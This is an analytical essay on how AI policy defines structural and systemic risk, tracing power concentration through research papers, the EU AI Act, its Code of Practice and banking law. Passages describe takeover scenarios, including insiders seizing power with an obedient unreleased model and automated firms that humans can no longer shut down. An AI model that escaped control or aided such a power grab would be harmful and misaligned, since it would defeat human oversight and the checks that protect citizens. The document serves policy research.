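# Structural and Systemic Risk in AI Policy: What Each Term Covers and Whether Power Concentration Is Included

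## The documents, the terms and the question

In AI policy, structural risk is risk that comes from how artificial intelligence changes people's incentives and surroundings, or from how existing incentives shape how people build and use it. Two researchers set out this view in 2019. Governments have since written mostly about systemic risk, a term they use in more than one sense. In the European Union's AI Act, it is a legal category for risks specific to the most advanced models. In the International AI Safety Report, it covers broad social harm from the widespread use of AI. These terms are easy to confuse, but they do not cover the same harms.

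Concentration of power is a useful concern to follow through these documents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) already listed monopolistic markets among the bad outcomes that AI could cause without an accident or obvious misuse. The question is what happened to that concern when officials and their advisers wrote rules for AI companies.

### Why the category matters

Most discussions of AI risk start from two categories. Misuse risk, or malicious use, is the risk that someone uses an AI system to do harm, such as a fraudster who fakes a relative's voice to steal a pensioner's savings. Accident risk, or malfunction, is the risk that a system causes harm by behaving in a way its makers or users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits a cyclist.

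Each label suggests a different remedy. People think of stopping the fraudster by limiting access to the tool and punishing abuse, and of preventing the car accident with more careful engineers and sturdier software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both approaches consider only the last step in the chain of causes, the person or machine nearest the harm, and that policy then addresses only that step. Their structural perspective covers the earlier pressures that made the harm likely regardless of which person or machine was nearest.

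The boundary of "misuse" varies between documents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include unethical use generally, with malice as the clearest case. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) limits malicious use to causing harm intentionally. An employer who has software monitor every keystroke, and sincerely thinks this is good management, might be a misuser under the broader definition but not under the narrower one. Much of what people fear about concentrated power falls between the two definitions, because those who gain power usually think they should have it.

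Labels also affect who gets blamed. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discussed this in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about existential risk. Shah wrote that calling a product failure an "accident" tends to imply that the maker is at fault, as people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. This makes "structural" less useful in law, because a legal duty has to fall on someone.

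In EU law, the risk category determines the duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces, which falls in the top level. Software that scores exams is high-risk, so schools may use it only under conditions. The large models underneath such products have a separate category, systemic risk, and a company whose model falls into it must assess and mitigate that risk. If the company follows the EU's Code of Practice, it must also assign responsibility for this work within the firm. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles must get staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements for large models apply only to risks that count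 as systemic.

Two legal terms determine who has these duties. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products. The models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A provider is a company or public body that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A body that only uses an AI system under its own authority is a "deployer". A police force that buys a surveillance tool is therefore normally the deployer, and the firm that sold the tool has the provider's duties.

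### Four documents

The oldest document is an article with no legal force. Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, published it on 11 February 2019 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. The article is short and argues from examples, with no data of its own, and its contribution was a vocabulary.

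The AI Act is binding law. The legal scholar Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts it with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators elsewhere have mostly produced. The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Lawmakers have since amended it, and Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces a consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

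The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On 24 August the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm for AI, sent providers its first formal requests for information. It asked extra questions of providers whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

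The Act is less clear about what those providers must do. They have to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, a requirement that CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted is vague in practice. The Code of Practice supplies the missing detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's press release announcing the final version, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (10 July 2025). Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, deals with systemic risk, and it applies only to the few firms with the most advanced models.

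Signing the Code is voluntary, but a firm that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among those that have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. The Code is in effect the working rulebook for the firms that signed, so what its drafters included or left out matters more than its voluntary status would suggest.

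The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It grew out of the AI safety summit that governments held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributing experts and came out in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed on 15 October and 25 November 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The second edition, for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, came out in February 2026.

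Bengio and colleagues decline to recommend policies in either edition of the report, so nobody can comply with it or breach it, but it can still influence which risks officials regard as established. They sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warn in a footnote that the AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently.

### Three forms of power concentration

Power concentration is a lasting shift of economic, political or coercive power to a few people, firms or states, beyond the checks that used to constrain them. A company that leads for a year until a rival catches up does not meet this definition because its lead does not last. A government with new powers does not meet it either if courts can still review those powers and voters can take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration does not by itself amount to catastrophe,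 and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should explain how the influence turns harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The paper adds that spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe either, because it is unclear whether anyone could still monitor it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides power concentration into corporate and state forms. Reading legal texts calls for a third category, because a few people inside a company or ministry can take power from the institution they work for, and a rule about monopolies or police cameras would probably not cover them.

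Lawful market dominance is the most ordinary case. Suppose one company's model is so good and so cheap that most of a country's banks, hospitals and newspapers build on it. Without breaking any law, the company can raise its prices, change its terms and decide which uses to permit, and its customers have no alternative. There are reasons to expect something like this. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a cost that keeps most would-be rivals out. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economists Korinek and Vipra, who found that economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and talent push the market for such models towards concentration. It also cites Zingales for the point that a dominant firm has both the money and the motive to buy political influence,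 which can then protect its market position.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a more speculative argument that a company could outgrow its rivals without doing anything they aren't also doing. Suppose two companies follow the same growth path, with one a year ahead. If output grows by 10% a year, the leader stays 10% larger than the follower. If growth speeds up until output doubles every year, the same one-year lead makes the leader twice as large. The argument depends on growth continuing to accelerate, which is a large assumption.

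A model that obeys its owner perfectly makes dominance worse through ordinary commerce. Customers pay for reliability, and the better the model works, the less reason they have to keep a second supplier or the staff who used to do the job. When the customer's interests conflict with the owner's, an obedient model serves the owner's.

The second form is the growth of state power over citizens. To find out who had attended a protest, an interior ministry once needed officers to watch the footage, match the faces and search the files, so it could do this only for some protests and some people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI sharply cuts the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance, which discourages people from speaking freely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that democratic governments have also been investing more in such tools.

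Obedience matters more here, because the officers were a check: they could leak, stall or refuse. For citizens, the worst surveillance system is therefore one that makes no mistakes and never disobeys. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues similarly about whole regimes. It says that even a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need one if AI that follows the dictator's commands could do the work.

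*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own models internally, describes how a small group could seize power. In its hypothetical scenario, a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the firm's next, unreleased system, nobody oversees them properly, and they begin to use it to gather power for themselves. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom may talk or lose their nerve, but a perfectly obedient system can replace most of them. The paper also raises a legal difficulty, since a system the firm is still developing and has not put on the market may not yet count as a general-purpose AI model under Article 3.

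So making AI do exactly what its operators want, which is how engineers would prevent an accident, does not help with any of the three forms and may make them worse. The third form is also plainly misuse. The first need not be misuse, and whether the second is depends on who is judging the government.

### The yardstick

Saying that a concern "survived" into regulation could mean anything from a passing mention to a ban. Sorting survival into four grades makes the claim easier to check.

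1. Named in the text. The words, or a plain equivalent, appear somewhere, even if only in a preamble or a list of examples.
2. Defined. The text settles what counts, well enough for two readers to sort the same case the same way.
3. Required to be assessed. An identifiable party has to look for the risk and estimate it.
4. Required to be reduced. That party has to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, or hold the product back.

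The safety chapter of the Code illustrates the upper grades. CSET lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm is and compares the result with limits it has set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It should release the model only once every risk is at an acceptable level. This is the fourth grade, but it is weaker than it sounds because the companies choose the acceptable level themselves.

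The third grade is already hard for a concern like power concentration to meet. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A company can run an experiment to test whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen, but it is much less clear what experiment would show that the model is making the company too powerful, or who at the company would want to run it.

The grades do not always come in order. Drafters can require a firm to assess something they never defined, which leaves the firm largely to decide what to look for. A general duty to look for "other risks" reaches the third grade only if a firm could not leave the concern out and still comply. A text may also reach a high grade for one form of power concentration and none for another, so each form needs a separate assessment. Legal force is separate from the grade, because a duty in a voluntary code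 is less binding than the same duty in the Act. The International AI Safety Report can reach only the first two grades, since it imposes no duties.

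## Structural risk in the research literature

### The one-agent test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint about the last step in the causal chain raises the practical question of whose behaviour would have to change to make a harm much less likely. People who think in terms of misuse or accidents expect most of the danger to go away if one individual, a malicious user or a careless engineer, behaves better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume instead that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved quite differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

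This test is the closest thing to a definition in their article. The word "structural" comes from social science, where "structure" means the incentives and surroundings people act within, and "agency" means what they choose to do.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways of 1914 as a historical example. European armies planned to mobilise by train, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a series of mostly defensive decisions into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and they worked as designed. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it.

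They use such cases to draw up questions to ask about any new technology. Does it make defence hard to tell from attack? Does it spread easily to people who could abuse it? Does it create uncertainty and misunderstanding? Does it create trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance? Does it make a competition seem winner-take-all?

### Two directions of influence

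AI can change the structure people act in, and the existing structure can change how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat these two effects separately.

Their main example of AI's effect on structure is nuclear deterrence. A state deters a nuclear attack by keeping a second-strike capability, meaning enough hidden or protected weapons to retaliate after a first strike. If AI helps a rival find the state's submarines and missile launchers by analyzing sensor data, even a government that only wants to defend itself has a reason to fire first in a crisis. The resulting war could be fought without any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They see similar pressure in cyber conflict, where each state may break into the other's networks early for fear of falling behind.

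They also give economic examples. AI may bring increasing returns to scale, so that a company becomes more efficient as it grows. That favours big companies and can lead to monopolistic markets. AI may also make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, and easier to collect and sell personal data. They add that some of these outcomes, such as the erosion of privacy, can also result from malice.

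They use the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 to show how structure affects AI. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

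The Uber crash is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best-documented example, but it fits their test badly. The victim would probably have lived if the engineers had left the brake on, so a reckless decision explains that one crash well enough. The case looks structural only when we ask how likely such crashes are in general, because other engineers under the same pressure would probably have made the same tradeoff. This is a fair reading, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe phrase their test in terms of the level of risk. But they don't say how big an "agent" can be. Uber's chief executive could have relieved much of the pressure alone. If a chief executive or a whole company counts as one agent, fewer risks are structural than if only individual engineers do, and this matters a good deal when the concern is that one company has become very large.

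If no single party can remove a risk, many parties have to change together. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can alter every company's incentives at once through regulation and liability. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle to this is that regulators lack resources and expertise. No authority can do the same between countries, and a country that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage while gaining little safety. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed.

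They therefore want governments to start working on shared norms and institutions. These require a common definition of the problem, agreement on what is unacceptable, technical means to monitor compliance, and enough political will to punish violations. Their precedents are the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited Soviet and American missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They caution that such agreements may work only for a while, and the United States did leave the missile treaty in 2002. They also want historians and social scientists involved in AI policy, because they study how wars and segregation can arise without anyone intending them. They do not mention competition law, although it is an established collective remedy for one of the harms they list.

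### A way of looking, or a kind of risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called their idea a perspective, but other people soon began to use "structural risks", in the plural, for a third category beside accidents and misuse. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks, and cites the 2019 article for the third. In *What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Justin defines structural risks as bad outcomes that build up from many events, so that nobody can blame a particular actor or action. Justin's example is petroleum, which brought rising seas, microplastics and belligerent oil states.

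Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jess Whittlestone tried to clear up what "structural risk" means in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), which is based largely on a talk by Zwetsloot. They hold that "structural" is first of all a perspective, one that examines how incentives make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful. Anyone can examine any risk this way, including an ordinary accident or misuse, so there is no fixed list of structural risks.

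It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. If regulators could prevent 60 of every 100 self-driving crashes by removing commercial pressure, and 70 of the same 100 by training engineers better, the shares would add up to 130. This is because many of the crashes happen only when both causes are present, so either remedy would prevent them. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest two questions that can be answered: how important are structural causes for a particular risk, and how much would changing incentives reduce that risk compared with other measures?

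They nonetheless keep two categories, which correspond to the two directions in the 2019 article. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, or the spread of language models that people can misuse if researchers release them because their careers reward publication. The second is "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes, such as nuclear war after the loss of a secure second strike. This category also includes monopolistic markets. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that AI may contribute to these by making it easier to coordinate work inside a large company, which removes one of the usual disadvantages of being big. Both categories intentionally overlap with accidents and misuse.

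Clarke and Whittlestone allow that structural risks could still be defined as those in which incentives matter most, but warn that the category's boundaries would be vague. In a later comment under the post, its author was more sceptical of the whole vocabulary and thought it mostly added confusing abstraction. Things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or bad incentives, often all three together, and it is unclear what it means for a harm to be "mostly" due to one of them.

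Clarke and Whittlestone have the stronger argument logically, but their reading of structural risk as a perspective is hard to put into law. A statute can require a company to assess the items on a list, but can hardly penalise it for failing to adopt the right perspective. Regulation that covers structural risk therefore has to treat it as a category, even though the category's boundaries are vague. Researchers have often not chosen between the two readings. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), for example, presents its subject as "a current structural risk" and in the same passage refers to taking "a structural risk perspective".

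### Krueger's objection

In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (January 2023), the AI safety researcher David Krueger criticized the older pair of terms. Krueger wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects) is structural, "like climate change". Krueger recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's clarifications as a primer, even though a claim about the majority of risk makes no sense on their first reading. The claim does make sense as a rough statement about a category, meaning that the danger comes mostly from incentives.

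Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. In Krueger's view, calling such a disaster an "accident" excuses the companies, which should have known better and in some cases did. "Misuse" doesn't fit either, because it suggests that someone wanted the disaster. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but plenty of people will accept some chance of it in return for a large personal benefit.

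A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post uses legal terms to set out a scale of blame. From most to least blameworthy, the levels are intent, where someone wants the harm; oblique intent, where they know it will be a side effect; recklessness, where they know there is a chance of it; negligence, where they should have known of that chance; and accident, where nobody could have expected them to foresee it. "Misuse" fits the top of this scale and "accident" the bottom, and Krueger is worried about everything in between.

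AI researchers had been using "accident" more loosely than lawyers do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. Under that definition, harm caused by a company's gross negligence can still count as an accident. Krueger granted that the simplification had probably been useful in that paper for showing that AI could do harm without malicious intent, but thought that people had since come to treat accident and misuse as the only categories of risk.

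Much of the reply concerned the word "accident". John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, said that in industry it usually means a painfully obvious risk that somebody failed to mitigate. Rohin Shah made a stronger argument, that people do blame manufacturers for accidents, and Krueger accepted part of it. But Krueger thought the word also had a practical drawback, because people who hear it conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

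Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of advanced AI, made the most serious defence of the distinction between accident and misuse. If an AI kills everyone, Byrnes argued, it matters whether the people who switched it on wanted that, and newcomers to the subject tend to assume they did. Byrnes wanted a pair of terms to separate the two cases. But Byrnes also described a war in which both sides use AI that does what their generals ask, and the fighting wipes out humanity. Nobody loses control of a system in that war, and Byrnes did not want to call either side's conduct misuse. Byrnes, the sharpest critic in the discussion, therefore agreed with the point Krueger cared about most, that "accident vs misuse" is a poor dichotomy for existential risk. The dispute over what "accident" connotes remained unresolved.

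*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) challenges Krueger on different grounds. It argues that AI companies may drift towards failure through ordinary organisational dynamics, "not through negligence or malice". A company could complete every safety test and review and still drift, because the drift happens within those procedures. If so, some failures have no culprit anywhere on the lawyers' scale, and threatening people with blame will not prevent them. The evidence is a pattern common to three past technological disasters. Because these cases were chosen for ending in disaster, they can't show how many organisations had the same dynamics and avoided it, so they are better evidence that drift is possible than of how common it is.

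One commenter on Krueger's post, Scott Emmons, asked where the word "structural" came from, since the engineering literature on system safety uses "systemic". The two ideas are close. Under the heading "systemic factors", *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) criticises older methods of hazard analysis that look for one root cause and trace a direct path from it to the failure. Modern systems have feedback loops and several causes at once, so those methods miss a lot. The paper recommends looking at diffuse causes, such as an organisation's safety culture. Its criticism is nearly the same as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint about the last step in the chain. Financial regulators had already given "systemic risk" a different meaning, but a reader who started with this paper might reasonably have expected the term to have the paper's meaning in AI policy.

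### Kilian's three classes

Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) is the most ambitious attempt to turn structural risk into a field of study. It defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within society, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. This definition is much wider than the one-agent test, and it is hard to think of an AI risk it clearly excludes.

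Kilian sorts structural risks into three classes. In the first, the structure comes before the hazard. For example, software developers' strong custom of publishing their work openly could spread an unsafe model before anyone understands its flaws. In the second, the AI system comes first and changes society, as when social media algorithms gradually shift what people want to read and believe. The third class is harmful feedback loops, as when companies race to release models and cut corners on safety, governments invest more because they fear falling behind, and the investment speeds up the race. The first two classes roughly match the two directions described in 2019. Kilian adds the third because feedback loops can escalate, and admits that deciding which cause came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem".

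Measures that reduce one risk can increase another. Restricting access to AI models is the standard answer to misuse, but it also leaves the most capable systems with the companies that built them. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that controlling who gets a model puts power in a few hands. Kilian accepts this concern but fears that fully open publication would arm hostile states and criminals, and prefers intermediate degrees of openness.

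Kilian names trust, power and incentives as the forces behind structural risk, and proposes an index to track it, modelled on the political risk indices that governments and investors use. The index would score countries or organisations on four dimensions: how fast AI spreads, how far businesses and armed forces build it into their work, what policies are in place, and how much people and organisations depend on it. The data would come partly from published statistics and partly from expert judgement of press reports. Although power is one of the three forces, none of the four dimensions measures who holds it. A country where one company supplied all the AI could get the same score for dependence as a country with ten competing suppliers.

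Kilian calls structural risk "a distinct category" early in the paper and later says it is clearer as a perspective. The paper is conceptual and tests none of its causal claims, including the one about race dynamics. Its classes are therefore more useful as a list of things to look for than as findings.

### Google DeepMind's fourfold division

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took up the term "structural risk" in April 2025, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes how a developer might prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Rohin Shah is the lead author, and the co-authors include Scott Emmons and Dafoe, who had by then moved to DeepMind.

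Shah and colleagues name four areas of risk. In misuse, a user deliberately has the system cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In mistakes, the system causes such harm unknowingly. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's conduct, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm. This definition extends the one-agent test of 2019 to AI systems. Shah and colleagues say that they grouped risks by the kind of remedy each needs, and that the four areas overlap and leave gaps.

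The paper later describes structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes build up slowly enough that people in principle have plenty of time to respond. The two descriptions don't cover the same cases. A nuclear crisis that escalates within hours could pass the one-agent test, but whether people had "plenty of time" depends on when one starts counting. Its examples also include the stability of dictatorships, which at least one human usually does intend.

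Shah and colleagues define structural risks but leave them out of scope. They explain that the category is much bigger than the others, that each risk in it often needs its own solution, and that a developer is badly placed to provide one because the solutions often require new norms or institutions. What counts as a solution may also be a political question. They add that better alignment techniques would still help, since a government that wants to regulate model behavior needs developers who can make models behave as specified.

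This is reasonable for a technical paper and almost inevitable given the definition. If no change by one party would prevent a harm, no safety plan for one company will prevent it. The 2019 article concluded that parties should act together, but a developer writing alone can conclude that the problem belongs to somebody else. Any regulation that gives each company its own duties and checks them one company at a time faces the same difficulty.

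### Where power concentration went

The 2019 article mentions monopolistic markets and privacy erosion, which bears on state power, but it does not discuss anyone seizing power. Dafoe's list was longer by 2020 and included global markets becoming more oligopolistic, cheaper surveillance and repression, and, at the extreme, totalitarianism robust enough to last and to cover the world. Dafoe discussed these alongside risks for which it is hard to fault any one person or group, so the structural view then included both corporate dominance and state power.

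Later authors mostly classified deliberate seizures of power as misuse. When they described a gradual process for which no one in particular was responsible, power usually passed to AI systems rather than to a group of people.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, both then at Berkeley, described the second kind of story in detail. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms on the scale of a whole society by who is accountable for them. Their method is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions borrowed from the way safety engineers trace faults:

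1. Did one unified group create the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference, in which the harm is a side effect of pursuing something like profit or influence.
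5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponisation, which covers war, civil war and law enforcement.

Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe for Type 1, the structural type. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Their fictional example is the "production web". Competing companies automate their management because those that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies come to trade mainly with one another because it's faster, until together they can mine, build and ship without human input. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they don't, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them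 down.

No one becomes powerful in the production web scenario, though it concerns power, and Critch and Russell's taxonomy has no type for cases where a few people end up with control. A company's lawful dominance could fall under Type 4 if the company foresaw some harm and accepted it for profit, and police surveillance could fall under Type 6. Both classifications depend on what the creators expected and wanted, not on how much power anyone holds afterwards. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers scenarios in which everyone dies, points out that Critch and Russell's scheme does not track whether humans cause a catastrophe or how many take part. The number of participants matters for power concentration because obedient AI could replace most of the conspirators a coup would otherwise need.

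*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), published the same month, lists four sources of risk: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It classes races as the "environmental/structural" cause, and describes military and corporate competition leading people to hand more and more decisions to AI until humanity has lost power. A deliberate grab for power fits better under malicious use. Shah and colleagues cite the paper in their discussion of misuse, for the point that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people's help. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explicitly separates "catastrophic aligned AGI misuse", which includes a group using obedient AI to dominate the world, from the "accumulative" risk that competition gradually transfers power to AI systems.

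The replies to Krueger contain the same division. Rob Bensinger defended the accident and misuse labels partly because they handle totalitarianism well. It counts as misuse because the developers of such a system would get what they intended. If a would-be dictator loses control of the AI, Bensinger classes the result as an accident, because the dictator's plans no longer make a difference. Another commenter, Evan Murphy, thought "misuse" was still a good name for what people might do with AI that obeys them. Krueger partly agreed, but wanted the field to concentrate on human extinction, because lesser abuses easily become "too political" and make it harder to coordinate. That difficulty is real, but it is a reason for leaving out concentrated power that is unrelated to how likely or harmful it is.

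Shah and colleagues split concentrated power between two categories of risk. They warn under misuse that AI may concentrate power in the individuals who control it. They list surveillance and dictatorships that AI makes harder to dislodge under structural risks, which they set aside. Their structural examples do not include monopolistic markets, which Dafoe had helped to put on the 2019 list; the nearest is growing inequality. Kilian does include corporate power, and describes how the race for AI makes governments dependent on a small group of technology companies, which amounts to "a subtle form of state capture".

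DeepMind's four risk categories also don't cover a seizure of power by a company's own leaders. Misuse, as Shah and colleagues define it, goes against the developer's intent. If a rogue employee steals the model to gain power, that is misuse, and limiting how many people can access the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as the paper proposes, would help prevent it. If the company's leaders use the model for the same purpose, it isn't misuse, because the developer intends the harm. It is neither misalignment nor a mistake, because the system is doing what its developer wants and knows what it is doing. It isn't structural either, because the harm is intended and the leaders might prevent it by changing their minds.

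## Systemic risk in banking and platform law

In banking, systemic risk is the danger that a bank can look sound when a supervisor inspects it alone and still bring down others or fail along with them. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the term's use in policy mainly to the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, which dealt with payments between banks. The term became prominent with the financial crisis of 2008, and an EU law on online platforms gave it a different meaning before AI lawmakers took it up.

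### The financial definition

In April 2009, G20 leaders asked how to tell which parts of the financial system needed closer oversight. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). The guidance defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by a breakdown in all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, where people make and buy ordinary goods and services.

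A fall in house prices is a systemic event if it weakens banks so much that they cut credit, but not if it leaves families poorer while banks go on lending as before. Trouble that stays within the financial sector doesn't count either. The underlying problem is that each bank weighs its own risks against its own returns and has little reason to consider what its failure would do to everyone else.

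EU law defines systemic risk similarly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board, now refers to serious harm to the real economy and to the functioning of the EU's internal market.

### How one failure becomes several

Suppose bank B has lent €10 billion to bank A, C has lent the same amount to B, and D has lent the same amount to C. Then A fails. Anyone who lent to a failed bank gets back only 40% of the money. A bank fails when its losses exceed its capital, which is what it owns minus what it owes.

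| Bank | Capital before | Loss on its €10bn loan | Capital after |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (lent to A) | €5bn | €6bn | −€1bn, fails |
| C (lent to B) | €4bn | €6bn | −€2bn, fails |
| D (lent to C) | €8bn | €6bn | €2bn, survives |

C never dealt with A and may not have known that B did. D survives with a quarter of its capital. If the law requires €8 of capital for every €100 of loans, D could lend up to €100 billion before the crisis and only €25 billion after it. The real economy suffers when D's business customers can't renew their loans.

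This result depends on the 40% figure. B's losses exceeded its capital by only €1 billion, and if B's lenders had lost only that amount, C would have survived and the chain would have ended. This kind of contagion continues only if failure itself destroys value, for example because a bank in trouble has to sell assets in a hurry. The IMF, BIS and FSB note that such sales can also hurt other institutions that hold the same assets.

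Banks can also fail together without owing each other anything. Suppose B, C and D had made no loans to other banks, but each owned €50 billion of similar mortgages, and the mortgages lost 12% of their value. Each bank would lose €6 billion, and B and C would fail as before. This common exposure can make a group of small banks as dangerous as one large bank.

Of these two mechanisms, only common exposure clearly passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test. A change at one bank can stop a chain of losses. With €2 billion more capital, B would have survived, and C and D would have lost nothing. With common exposure, C would still have failed if B alone had stayed out of mortgages. Financial systemic risk therefore only partly overlaps with structural risk.

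### Acting on the network and on the largest banks

The IMF, BIS and FSB give three main criteria for judging how much an institution matters to the financial system. Size is the volume of services the institution provides. Substitutability is how easily others could provide those services if it failed. Interconnectedness is how far its distress would spread through its contracts. Size alone is not enough to judge an institution's importance. A clearing house, for example, stands between the two sides of a trade and makes sure that both get what they are due. Other firms may have little money at stake in it, but they can't complete their trades without it, which makes it a single point of failure.

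Some remedies change the network of debts between banks. If bank A owes bank B €10 billion and B owes A €8 billion, an agreement to net the two debts leaves A owing B €2 billion, which is the most B can lose if A fails. The Lamfalussy Report set minimum standards for netting between banks in different countries.

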